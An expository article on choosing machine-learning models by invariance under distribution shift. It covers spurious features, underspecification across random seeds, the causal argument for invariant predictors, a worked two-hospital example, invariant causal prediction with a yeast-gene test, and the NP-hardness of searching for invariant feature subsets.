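# Invariance-based model selection under distribution shift

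## What does it mean to choose a model, and what goes wrong when conditions change?

A statistical or machine-learning model is a function that takes an input, such as a medical image, and returns an output, such as a diagnosis. Practitioners usually choose the model that makes the fewest errors on data held back from training. Invariance-based model selection instead prefers a model whose predictive relationship, error or behaviour stays the same across changed conditions, such as a different hospital or a later year. The argument for it is that relationships that reflect causes persist, unlike coincidental ones.

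The same choice arises for models that do more than predict. A reward model is trained on human or AI preferences to score outputs, and developers use its scores to train a policy. A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that chooses actions or responses based on observations.

### Choosing by held-out error

Training sets a model's internal parameters, but people still have to choose the architecture (the layout of a neural network), the hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate), the features the model may use, and the checkpoint, or saved stage of training, to keep. Model selection means making these choices. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes choosing hyperparameters as a learning problem "at least as hard as fitting the model".

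The usual yardstick is risk, the expected loss of a model on a random example. Take a model f, a loss function ℓ that compares each prediction with the true outcome, and examples (X, Y) from a distribution P. The risk is then

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with the expectation taken over P.

Because we don't know P exactly, empirical risk minimization (ERM) trains the model to minimize the average loss on the pooled training data instead of the expected loss under P. This average is a poor basis for comparing trained models, because a flexible enough model can memorize the training examples and reach zero loss on them but still predict poorly on new ones.

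Held-out data solve this problem. A classifier's error rate on n fresh examples from P is an unbiased estimate of its true error rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the held-out error understates the true error by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). The textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification*, from Dive into Deep Learning, calculates that t = 0.01 with 95% confidence requires roughly 15,000 examples. With k candidates, the chance that at least one estimate is off by that much grows at most k-fold, but because the bound shrinks exponentially in n, about 50,000 examples give the same guarantee for 1,000 candidates at once. This holds only if the analyst fixed the candidates in advance. An analyst who looks at the results, designs a new model in response and tests it on the same data can gradually overfit the held-out set too.

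In practice, choosing this way has worked rather well. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the ranking of image models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, transfers well to many other datasets, although the accuracy figures do not. The ranking even held on ImageNot, a noisy web dataset designed to resemble ImageNet only in size.

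### When the data change

The guarantee from held-out data covers only the distribution that produced them. An environment is one set of conditions under which people collect data, such as a hospital, a year or a source of prompts; many papers call this a "domain". The target environment is the one in which people will use the chosen model. Distribution shift is a difference between the data distribution in training and the one in use. Fit-based selection chooses the model with the lowest error on held-out data from the training environments. When there is a shift, it still finds a good model for those environments, but that model may perform poorly in the target environment.

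Shifts differ in what changes, and sometimes only the inputs do. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a recognition system trained mostly on photographs that has to classify paintings. A painted horse looks different from a photographed one, but the correct label is the same. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls this covariate shift, and uses "concept shift" for cases where the relationship between features and outcome changes. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* uses the example of names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States, so a translation system may need to give different outputs for the same sentence in different regions.

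The mix of subgroups can also change while everything within each subgroup stays the same. Suppose a model errs on 5% of cases from a group that makes up nine tenths of the training data, and on 30% of cases from the remaining tenth. Its overall error is 7.5%. If the proportions are reversed in the target environment, its overall error rises to 27.5%, even though its error rate within each group is unchanged.

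Changed relationships do the most damage when a model relies on a spurious feature, one that predicts the outcome in training through a relationship that can change elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink may have carried information that the rest of the image lacked, since a doctor can know things a photograph does not show. In that case, the most accurate model on held-out images would have to use the ink. But in a clinic that uses the model to help make the diagnosis, doctors will not have drawn the marks yet.

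### Causes, effects and interventions

In causal inference, a causal graph is a diagram of variables with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. The direct causes of an outcome are the variables whose arrows point into it. A structural equation gives the value of a variable as a function of its direct causes and random noise. An intervention replaces one of these equations, for instance by fixing a variable at a chosen value, and leaves the others unchanged. A hidden common cause is an unrecorded variable that influences two recorded ones, so that they vary together even if neither affects the other. For example, the unrecorded severity of a hospital's cases might determine both which scanner the staff use and how many patients turn out to be ill.

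A small example that Yu and colleagues discuss puts most of this to work. In slightly changed notation, the structural equations are

C = N₁,  Y = C + N₂,  S = Y + N₃.

Here Y is the outcome, C is its direct cause and S is one of its effects. The noise terms are independent with mean zero; N₁ and N₂ have variance σ², which depends on the environment, and N₃ has variance 1. With σ = 2 in training, the best linear predictor from both features is 0.2C + 0.8S, with a mean squared error of 0.8. The best predictor from C alone is C itself, with an error of 4. The predictor that uses S therefore has a much lower error on held-out data from this environment. If an intervention then fixes S at zero, as when the ink disappears from the skin, the error of the two-feature predictor rises to 6.56, while the error of C is still 4.

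### Three properties that share a name

Researchers use the word "invariance" for at least three properties, and a model can have one of them without the others.

The relationship between the chosen features and the outcome is invariant when the distribution of the outcome, given those features, is the same in every environment considered. An invariant predictor is one built on such features. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) uses a weaker condition, under which only the expected outcome given the features must be the same. In the example above, C meets the weaker condition because the average of Y given C equals C whatever σ is. C and S together don't meet it, because the best weights on them at σ = 0.1 are about 0.99 and 0.01, instead of 0.2 and 0.8.

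(b) The error is invariant when the model's risk is the same in every environment. A common measure is the variance of the risks across environments, which some training methods add to their objective as a penalty. This property can favour a different model. When σ falls from 2 to 0.1, the error of C falls from 4 to 0.01, while the error of 0.2C + 0.8S falls only from 0.80 to 0.64. Selecting for equal errors would therefore favour the predictor that uses the spurious feature, even though its error is 64 times that of C in the second environment.

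(c) The output is invariant if it stays the same when the input changes in a way that should not matter. This is a property of single examples, and checking it requires deciding which changes are irrelevant, but not a second environment. D'Amour and colleagues describe such tests as contrastive evaluations. In one, a language model rates how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking", and then how similar it is to "a man is walking". A model that has learned no association between the profession and gender should give both pairs the same rating on average.

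A predictor that returns the same answer for every input has property (c) perfectly but is useless. The other two properties are also insufficient on their own. Yoshida and Slavakis point out that a model making random predictions satisfies their invariance condition too (strictly, only if the average outcome is the same in all environments). Any workable selection rule therefore has to require some accuracy as well as stability.

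### Models that tie on held-out data

Relying on the ink markings improves a model's accuracy on held-out data but makes it worse in the clinic. D'Amour and colleagues drew attention to a different problem, in which held-out data do not distinguish good models from bad ones. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models with about the same held-out risk. Their simplest example is an epidemic, where the early growth rate of infections depends on the transmission rate β and the average length of infection D only through the difference β − 1/D. Countless pairs of values therefore fit the first weeks equally well, and some of them predict peaks that are orders of magnitude apart.

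To look for the same thing in neural networks, they retrained a pipeline many times, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed (the number that fixes the random elements of training). They then ran the resulting models through stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs designed to probe one particular weakness. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, around twenty times as much. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. The effect depended on the test, and with altered brightness the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

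If some of the tied models behave well under shift, we can choose one of them without losing held-out accuracy. Ignoring the ink markings, by contrast, lowers held-out accuracy.

Later work supported this finding and made it more precise. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 smaller networks on ImageNet and separated real differences between runs from the noise of a finite test set. The real differences had a standard deviation of just 0.034 points on the distribution behind the standard test set and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a shifted test set. This effect is much smaller than the pixelation result, but the figure is still more than seven times the one without shift, and Jordan knew of no explanation for it. In practice, keeping the best of many runs usually means keeping a lucky one. When Jordan split the test set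 of a smaller image benchmark in two, the runs that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other. Fine-tuning the language model BERT-large was an exception, with large real differences between runs even without a shift.

A recent case from speech recognition is starker. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech model six times on 460 hours of clean recordings, changing only the random seed. Word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out speech from the same source, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different speech collection. The seed that did best on the original source did worst on Common Voice. Six runs is a small sample, but three runs of a larger model showed the same pattern, with differences of up to 0.06 points on the original source and 2.66 on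 Common Voice. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced but did not eliminate the seed's effect on error gaps between demographic groups.

These results are consistent with the stable rankings on ImageNet, which compare architectures. Architectures can differ by many points of accuracy, while reruns of a single pipeline typically differ by a fraction of a point. The results are still a reason to doubt narrow wins. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds variation between seeds to a statistical model of false claims in medical imaging, which raises the evidence needed to call one model better than another.

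Larger models may suffer less from this in one respect. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the word-by-word predictions of language models that differed only in their seed. Late in training, the larger models moved back towards agreement, while the smaller ones never did. However, this agreement is averaged over text, so the models may still disagree on unusual inputs. Such disagreement matters a great deal for reward models, because training a policy changes the outputs they have to score. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models that performed about equally well on familiar data could give very different rewards when used to align a language model.

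## Why should a model built on causes keep working under changed conditions?

Held-out error gives no reason to avoid a spurious feature such as the surgical ink. To prefer another model, we need some reason to expect that the relationship it relies on will hold in a clinic we have no data from. According to the causal argument, if the world consists of separate mechanisms, and the new conditions change some of them but not the one that produces the outcome, then the outcome will respond to its direct causes as it did before.

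### Separate mechanisms

The idea is older than machine learning. The economist Trygve Haavelmo (1944), in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, observed that simple relations often fit economic data surprisingly well and then break down on new data. He compared them to the relationship between the position of a car's gas pedal and its top speed. Tests on a flat, dry road could measure this relationship very accurately, and a driver could rely on the result, but it might fail as soon as any working part of the car changed. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold, because each describes one part of the mechanism regardless of changes in the others. Haavelmo called such laws highly autonomous and said that the pedal relationship had very little autonomy, a term he took from a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch.

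The pedal does cause the speed, but only through a long chain of parts. A relationship between two variables is therefore not dependable just because one is an upstream cause of the other.

Structural equations are now called autonomous, or modular, if replacing one of them leaves all the others unchanged. The definition of an intervention relies on this property. Mathematics can't settle whether moving to a different hospital changes some mechanisms and leaves the rest alone, because that depends on the hospitals.

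### From mechanisms to a stable prediction

Once we grant separate mechanisms, the rest follows in a few lines. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, give the argument as their Proposition 1, for linear structural equations without cycles. Suppose the equation for the outcome is

Y = β₁C₁ + … + βₖCₖ + ε,

where C₁ to Cₖ are all the direct causes of Y, and ε is noise that is independent of them. Suppose too that the environments differ only through interventions on variables other than Y. These may fix a variable at some value, change its noise or rewrite its equation. Then the distribution of Y given C₁ to Cₖ is the same in every environment.

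The proof is short, and the difficulty lies in the assumptions. No intervention changes the equation for Y, so the same coefficients and noise distribution apply in every environment. The noise also stays independent of the causes, which lie upstream of Y. Given the values of the causes, their weighted sum is fixed and only ε is random, so Y given its causes has the distribution of ε shifted by that sum in every environment. Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, states the result for arbitrary functions and calls the proof trivial.

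One assumption is that the set of causes is complete. Peters and colleagues warn that invariance may fail if we leave out a direct cause or replace it with an indirect one. But the proposition does not limit how much the causes themselves may shift. Even if a new hospital has far sicker patients, the right prediction for a patient with given values of C₁ to Cₖ stays the same.

When the noise is added to a function of the causes, as it is here, the mean squared error of the causal predictor equals the variance of ε in every environment (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026, *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*). Without that additive form, the error can rise if the new hospital has more patients whose outcomes are hard to predict, even though no better prediction from the causes exists.

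### Two hospitals

The earlier example of C, Y and S comes from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), *Invariant Risk Minimization*. A variant with two hospitals makes it possible to calculate what the causal predictor gains and loses. Let X₁ be a patient's exposure to a toxin, Y the severity of the illness that follows, and X₂ a symptom reading from an instrument:

Y = X₁ + N,  X₂ = Y + M.

All the terms have mean zero, and X₁, N and M are independent. The variance of N is 1 in every hospital. The variance v of X₁ and the variance t of the instrument noise M depend on the hospital. Hospital A has v = 1 and t = 0.1, while hospital B has v = 4 and t = 0.5.

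Take any linear predictor aX₁ + bX₂. Substituting the two equations, the amount by which it misses Y is

(1 − a − b)X₁ + (1 − b)N − bM,

and its mean squared error is therefore (1 − a − b)²v + (1 − b)² + b²t. Only the first term depends on a, and a = 1 − b makes it vanish in both hospitals at once. That leaves

error = (1 − b)² + b²t.

With equal samples from A and B, pooled regression minimizes the average of this error, which is the same formula with t set to its average, 0.3. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(1 − b) = 0.6b, so b = 10/13. The pooled model puts weight 10/13 on the symptom and 3/13 on the cause, and its mean error in training is 0.23. The predictor that uses X₁ alone has b = 0 and an error of exactly 1.

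| Hospital | t | X₁ alone | Pooled model | Best possible with both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (training) | 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.112 | 0.091 |
| B (training) | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.349 | 0.333 |
| New | 1 | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.500 |
| New | 1.6 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.615 |
| New | 9 | 1.000 | 5.379 | 0.900 |

Fit-based selection would choose the pooled model, since its error on held-out patients from A and B is less than a quarter of the other model's. In a new hospital with a poor instrument, at t = 9, the pooled model is a bad choice, and its error of 5.38 is larger than anyone could have guessed from the training data. But at t = 1 it still has a clearly lower error than the other model, even though the instrument's noise variance is twice that of the noisier training instrument.

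The two models perform equally well when (1 − b)² + b²t = 1, which gives t = 2/b − 1, or 1.6 for b = 10/13. Since pooled regression sets b to 1/(1 + average t), this value of t is always 1 plus twice the average noise in training. Here, the causal predictor is better only when the instrument noise is more than three times its level in hospital B.

The last column of the table gives the error of a model refitted to each hospital, with b = 1/(1 + t). Even at t = 9, the symptom reading slightly improves the prediction. The pooled model fails there because it gives the reading a weight that suited A and B. The causal predictor avoids this failure by ignoring the reading everywhere, but this discards useful information in every hospital in the table.

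### The lowest worst-case risk

Bühlmann states that, for linear models, the causal coefficients minimize the largest error over all environments, however extreme, that neither act directly on Y nor change its mechanism. Statisticians call such a solution minimax.

In the hospital example, if t can be anything up to some limit T, the lowest worst-case risk is T/(1 + T), at b = 1/(1 + T). As T grows, the best weight on the symptom shrinks to zero and the worst-case risk approaches 1, the error of predicting from X₁ alone. Interventions that disconnect the reading from the patient can cause larger errors. If the instrument gets stuck at a value k, a predictor with a = 1 − b has error 1 + b²(v + k²), which exceeds 1 for every non-zero b and grows without limit in k. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point by setting the effect to a million.

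The general proof assumes that every environment e in the set has a partner e′, also in the set, where the direct causes have the same distribution but the other features carry no further information about Y once we know the causes. In e′, no predictor has a lower risk than the causal one. The causal predictor has the same risk in e′ as in e, because the distribution of the causes and the distribution of Y given the causes are the same in both. Any other predictor's worst-case risk is therefore at least as high as the causal predictor's risk in e. This holds for every e in the set, so no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than the causal one.

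In *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020) call a condition of this kind controllability and extend it to features that a network computes from raw input. They use the example of a photograph of a dog on grass. A photographer can recreate the same light and wind in a studio with a blank background, so that only the dog is useful for classifying the picture. If the environments include studio pictures, a classifier that uses only the dog is minimax.

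The causal predictor is minimax only if some environment in the set removes all the information that the other features carry about Y. This condition can fail even when interventions on some feature are arbitrarily strong. Kühne and colleagues construct a case in which Y is a fair coin toss and a sensor reports the result. The sensor is always right in one mode and wrong with probability p in the other. Interventions can set the mode in any way, even depending on Y, but they can't alter the sensor. Y has no causes among the features, so the causal predictor always predicts 0.5, with a mean squared error of 0.25. A predictor that uses both the sensor and the mode has an error of at most p(1 − p), or 0.09 for p = 0.1, because the two together remain informative about Y however the mode is set.

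One reason to plan for such extreme environments is that people react to models. Kühne and colleagues describe an insurer who predicts claims from a car's safety features and its colour. A customer who learns this can choose another colour and pay less without becoming any less likely to claim, whereas fitting more safety features changes the actual risk as well as the prediction. Such reactions make exactly those features that predict the outcome without causing it less reliable, and they start only once the model is in use.

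### Where the argument breaks

Suppose hospital B starts giving an antidote that cancels the toxin's effect. Y is then noise unrelated to X₁. The error of the model that uses only X₁ rises from 1 to 5, but the pooled model's error rises only from 0.35 to 0.56, because the symptom reading still tracks how ill the patient is. When the mechanism that produces the outcome changes, a model built on effects can be much safer than one built on causes.

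Whether we describe this as a changed mechanism depends on what the hospital records. If the antidote dose is among the features, it is another direct cause whose distribution has shifted, and the distribution of Y given the toxin and the dose does not change. If the dose is not recorded, the relationship between X₁ and Y changes in a way the recorded features cannot explain. An unrecorded cause is harmless if it is independent of the recorded causes and has the same distribution in every environment, because it then behaves like noise. Little guarantees this in practice, and the requirement to include all direct causes is probably the hardest assumption to defend.

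A hidden common cause of the features and the outcome brings a further difficulty. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, write the outcome as Y = f(X) + ξ, where f is the causal function and the hidden variables influence both X and ξ. For any other function g, the risk in an environment is

E[(f(X) − g(X))²] + E[ξ²] + 2E[ξ(f(X) − g(X))].

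The middle term is the risk of f, and it never changes. If some intervention makes X independent of the hidden variables, the last term vanishes in that environment, so g can't do better than f there. One such environment in the set is enough to make f minimax. However, regression on the training data no longer yields f, because it also reflects the hidden variables' influence. In a linear Gaussian model with a single feature, the training distribution doesn't determine f.

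It is also hard to be sure that there are no hidden variables. Kühne and colleagues worked with a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a lamp and sensors. Its builders had published part of its causal graph, but tests on the training data contradicted the graph that this information suggested, perhaps because background light reached several sensors at once.

An unchanged mechanism is also of limited use outside the range in which we have observed it. If a new hospital treats patients with ten times the exposure, the old law still applies to them by Proposition 1, but we can't learn from the training data what the law is at that exposure. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if the class of functions is flexible enough, it is impossible to generalize to such cases without assuming how the function continues, for example in a straight line.

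Finally, the shifts may be mild. Koyama and Yamaguchi note that if every animal is photographed in its natural habitat, the background always helps, so a classifier that ignores it is not the best. In the hospital example, the shifts are mild when t is below 1.6. Anyone who knows a bound on the shifts can find a predictor with a lower worst-case risk than the causal one, but Christiansen and colleagues show that that predictor can do worse than the causal one if the bound is wrong.

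### Invariant without being causal

Under the assumptions of Proposition 1, a complete set of direct causes is invariant, but an invariant set need not consist of causes. Bühlmann traces the idea that causes give invariance to Haavelmo's work in the 1940s, and says that researchers began using invariance to infer causes only recently, with Peters and colleagues.

The simplest counterexample is a pair of identical environments. If we split one hospital's records at random and call the halves two environments, any set of features, even one that includes the ink markings, has the same relationship to the outcome in both. Comparing environments can reveal that a feature is spurious only if its relationship to the outcome differs between them.

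Interventions on the causes of Y can leave its distribution unchanged. In an example from Peters and colleagues, Y is the sum of its two causes, F and G, plus noise, and G equals −F plus separate noise. Without intervention, F cancels out of the sum, so Y equals the noise in G plus its own noise. Setting F to zero does not change this. Setting G to zero makes Y equal to F plus its own noise, and F has the same distribution as the noise in G. Y therefore has the same distribution in all three environments, and a predictor with no features is invariant. This depends on an exact cancellation, which Peters and colleagues regard as atypical.

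In a more ordinary case, the symptom's mechanism does not change. If the instrument noise had been 0.3 in both hospitals, the best weights would have been 3/13 on X₁ and 10/13 on X₂ in each. The pair would then have been as invariant as X₁ alone, with an error of 0.23 instead of 1. Kühne and colleagues study a set they call the stable blanket, which contains the direct causes of Y, those direct effects of Y that no intervention reaches (whether directly or through another effect of Y), and the other direct causes of these effects. They prove that, in every environment considered, the best predictor from this set has a risk no higher than that of the best predictor from the direct causes.

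It matters which environments are "considered". Bühlmann distinguishes the environments in the data from the much larger set in which we might use the model, and statistical tests of invariance can compare only the former. With t = 0.3 in both A and B, no test on their data could reject the symptom reading, but a model that uses it would still have an error of 5.38 in a third hospital with t = 9. Restricting the model to direct causes protects against changes to instruments that nobody has seen change yet. If there is good reason to trust the instrument, the restriction reduces accuracy without any benefit.

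### When the features are not causes

In much of machine learning, none of the features directly cause the outcome, so the advice to use only direct causes would leave no features at all. Eye disease, for example, damages the retina, and the damage appears in the pixels of a retinal photograph, but the pixels don't cause the disease. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, work out what invariance should mean more generally. They suppose that some unrecorded factor, such as the lighting in the room, affects the features but not the outcome. A hidden common cause links this factor to the outcome, and the strength of the link varies between environments. Staff in one clinic might leave the light on more often for patients with poor sight. The goal is a representation (features computed from the raw input) that would stay the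 same if only the lighting changed.

Wang and Veitch prove that only three families of causal structure fit this description. Each implies a different property we can check in data.

When the outcome causes the features, as in the retinal example, the distribution of the representation given the outcome is the same in every environment. Damaged retinas look alike in all clinics once differences in lighting are removed. The probability of disease given the photograph can still differ, because the disease may be more common in some clinics than in others. But when only the disease rate changes, the increase in error is limited. If 10% of patients are ill in the training clinic and 30% in the new one, errors on ill patients count three times as much and errors on healthy patients somewhat less, so the overall error can at most triple.

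When the features include both causes and effects of the outcome, as with a large battery of medical tests, the outcome given the invariant representation has the same distribution in every environment. This is the property in Proposition 1, and the invariant representation amounts to the direct causes. Wang and Veitch can conclude only for this structure, of the three, that an invariant representation gives a predictor that is optimal in every environment without further assumptions.

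In their remaining case, the shifting common cause affects the outcome directly. Their example is predicting whether readers will judge a product review helpful. Cheerful people may write more cheerful reviews and also call more reviews helpful, and book buyers may be more cheerful than electronics buyers. Here the distribution of the representation is the same for all products, but its relationship to the outcome can change arbitrarily, so invariance offers no guarantee about the error.

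Imposing the wrong property can make a model worse. Requiring the features to have the same distribution in hospitals A and B would rule out X₁, whose variance is 1 in one hospital and 4 in the other, even though it is the only feature with a stable relationship to the outcome. Wang and Veitch suggest that imposing the wrong property explains some of the disappointing results of invariance methods, because in many benchmark tasks the outcome causes the features, while the methods being tested enforce a property that suits a different causal structure.

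Altering the inputs directly avoids this problem. If we vary the brightness of each retinal photograph and require the same output every time, we enforce output invariance, which is appropriate under all three structures. Ideally the alterations would cover every form the irrelevant factor can take, but we rarely know them all. We also have to be sure that an alteration doesn't change the correct output. For example, changing the colour of a bird in a photograph may turn it into a different species.

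## How can data from several environments reveal which model is invariant?

The causal argument supports a predictor built on all the direct causes of the outcome, but those causes still have to be identified from data. Peters and colleagues used invariance to look for them. If the complete set of direct causes has the same relationship to the outcome in every environment, then a set of features whose relationship changes cannot be that set. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), eliminates such sets and keeps only the features that appear in all the remaining ones.

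### Testing every subset

ICP needs samples from at least two environments, with the same p features and the same outcome Y recorded in each. It has three steps:

1. For each subset of the features, including the empty one, test the hypothesis that one linear regression of Y on those features, with one distribution of residuals (the differences between Y and its predicted values), fits every environment.
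2. Keep every subset for which the test does not reject this hypothesis at a chosen level α, such as 5%.
3. Output the intersection of the kept subsets, meaning the features that belong to all of them.

Peters and colleagues propose two tests for the first step. The slower one fits a regression to all environments but one, checks whether its errors in the remaining environment are larger than expected by chance, and repeats this for each environment. The faster one fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of its residuals in each environment with those in the other environments.

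In the two-hospital example, exposure to a toxin (X₁) causes illness (Y), which determines a symptom reading (X₂). Hospital B has more varied exposures and a noisier instrument than hospital A. Two features give four subsets, and with very large samples the tests would compare these values:

| Features used | Quantity compared | Hospital A | Hospital B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of Y | 2 | 5 | Rejected |
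| X₂ | Residual variance | 0.095 | 0.45 | Rejected |
| X₁ and X₂ | Weight on X₂ | 0.91 | 0.67 | Rejected |
| X₁ | Weight on X₁; residual variance | 1; 1 | 1; 1 | Kept |

Only one subset survives, so the output is X₁. ICP rejects the more accurate pair because the two hospitals need different weights.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

With probability at least 1 − α, ICP selects only direct causes. The set of all direct causes satisfies the invariance hypothesis, so a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. When the test accepts this set, ICP's output, which is the intersection of all accepted sets, can contain only direct causes.

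ICP therefore needs no correction for the number of tests, even though it runs 2^p of them. Only the test of the true set of causes has to be correct. Mistakes about other subsets can affect how many of the causes ICP returns, but they cannot add a feature that is not a cause.

The guarantee requires a valid test and the conditions that make direct causes invariant. No environment may intervene on Y or change its mechanism, any unrecorded cause must behave like independent noise, and no hidden common cause may link Y to its direct causes. The two tests above also assume a linear relationship. But the analyst doesn't need to know which features differ between environments or why.

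An analyst can also create environments without an experiment, by splitting one dataset on any variable that Y does not affect. Peters and colleagues did this with records of 4,739 American school pupils to study what determines whether a pupil later earns a bachelor's degree. They put pupils who lived within ten miles of a four-year college in one environment and the rest in the other. Of the 8,192 subsets of features, the test kept 1,565, and only two features had a clear effect in all of them: the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree. This result is plausible, but nobody can check it by experiment. Splitting on a consequence of Y would break the guarantee. For example, if we split patients by whether they went into intensive care, the two groups would differ in severity at the same exposure only because of how we chose them.

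When the assumptions fail, ICP often selects no features, because with enough data the test rejects every subset. If some subset happens to pass, ICP can still select features that are not direct causes of Y. Peters and colleagues show that, under further conditions, the features selected in that case are at least direct or indirect causes of Y.

Simulations compared invariant causal prediction (ICP) with other methods in 100 settings, with 1,000 random datasets each. ICP kept the rate of false claims at or below the intended 5%, while the rate for every competing method reached 40% or more in some settings. However, ICP was best at recovering exactly the right set of variables in only 23 settings, while LiNGAM, a method that relies on noise not following a bell curve, was best in 54.

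### Why the output is often empty

An empty output always satisfies the guarantee, and ICP often produces one, sometimes because there is too little data. With ten patients from each hospital and normally distributed severity, a standard test at the 5% level detects the difference between variances of 2 and 5 only about a quarter of the time. When the test fails to detect it, ICP keeps the empty subset, so the intersection of the kept subsets is empty. With 100 patients from each hospital, the test almost always detects the difference.

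Finding the causes of Y requires environments that disturb those causes. If the hospitals had the same variance of exposure and differed only in their instruments, the distribution of Y would be identical in both, and ICP would keep the empty subset however many patients they had. Changes to an effect of Y can show that it is not a cause, but they are not enough to find the causes. Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear models with Gaussian noise, the causes can be identified from one experiment on each feature, or from a single second environment in which the noise in all the features changes at once by random amounts.

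The subsets that the test keeps may also have no variables in common. If the hospitals recorded two nearly identical measurements of exposure, the test might keep each of them on its own. The intersection would then be empty, even though either measurement gives a good invariant predictor. This is a drawback for anyone who wants a usable model rather than a list of causes.

Even when the intersection is not empty, it can leave out useful features. For example, if the instruments were equally noisy in both hospitals, ICP would keep both X₁ alone and the more accurate pair, but would output only X₁.

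An empty output can therefore mean that the environments are too similar, the samples are too small, several explanations fit, or no subset passed. Only the last is evidence against the assumptions, so it helps to check the list of kept subsets as well as their intersection.

### A test on yeast genes

The most direct check of ICP uses measurements of gene activity in yeast. The data cover 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lack one gene. Peters and colleagues treated the ordinary samples as one environment and the pooled deletion strains as the other. They took each gene in turn as the outcome and used ICP to look for other genes that control its activity.

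They divided the deletion strains into three groups. To judge whether gene G affects another gene, they ran ICP without the group containing the strain that lacks G, and used that strain to see what deleting G does. They also left out any strain that lacked the outcome gene, because deleting that gene intervenes on Y. They counted a claim as confirmed if deleting G pushed the outcome gene's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its distribution in ordinary yeast. About 9.2% of randomly chosen gene pairs would pass this test.

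The held-out deletions confirmed six of the eight effects that ICP predicted and the data could check. They confirmed only one or two of the eight strongest predictions from each competing method. Random guessing would get more than four out of eight right less than once in a thousand attempts.

Eight claims is a small sample, and the result depended partly on the settings. The main analysis discarded an outcome gene unless at least one subset fitted it reasonably well. With a looser requirement, ICP produced 21 claims, and the deletions confirmed nine. The slower test was less affected by this change, with three of four claims confirmed under the strict requirement and six of seven under the looser one.

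ICP also missed almost all the real effects. If 9.2% of all the pairs that the deletions could check are real effects, there were roughly 800,000 of them, although this figure includes indirect effects, which ICP is not designed to detect. The deletions tested whether the genes ICP selected were causes, not whether a model built on them predicts well under new conditions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that invariance can identify causes, but only indirect evidence for using ICP to choose a predictor.

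### The cost of the search

Each additional feature doubles the number of subsets, so 25 features give more than 33 million. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* that ICP and a related exhaustive method took over half an hour with 25 features.

The search can stop early if the test keeps the empty subset or two subsets with no feature in common, because the output must then be empty. A non-empty output requires testing every subset. For the yeast data, Peters and colleagues therefore used an ordinary regression method to pick ten candidate genes for each outcome, and tested only subsets of up to three, which leaves 176 subsets per outcome. The guarantee then depends on the regression step not missing a cause.

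A cleverer search cannot avoid this computation in general. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, suppose we have just two environments and know exactly how the features vary with one another and with Y in each. They ask whether any subset of the features has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both environments. Checking a given subset is easy, but they prove that deciding whether such a subset exists is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

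The proof turns 3SAT, a known hard problem, into a question about regressions. A 3SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "v₁ is true, or v₂ is false, or v₃ is true", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. Each condition has seven satisfying combinations of values. The proof creates one feature for each of these combinations, plus one extra feature for the whole problem. In the first environment, the features are uncorrelated and every coefficient is 1. In the second, features that stand for incompatible combinations are correlated, which changes their coefficients if a subset of features contains both. The proof sets the numbers so that a subset has the same coefficients in both environments only if it contains the extra feature and exactly one combination for each condition, with no contradictions. Such a subset gives a solution to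 the 3SAT problem. Since k conditions need only 7k + 1 features, a fast method for finding invariant subsets would also solve 3SAT quickly.

Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can always answer correctly in time polynomial in the number of features. Collecting more data wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes the covariances are known exactly. The problem remains hard when there is at most one invariant solution, and even when coefficients close to an invariant solution would be enough. Choosing a few useful features for an ordinary regression is easier in this respect, because fast approximate methods work well under mild conditions.

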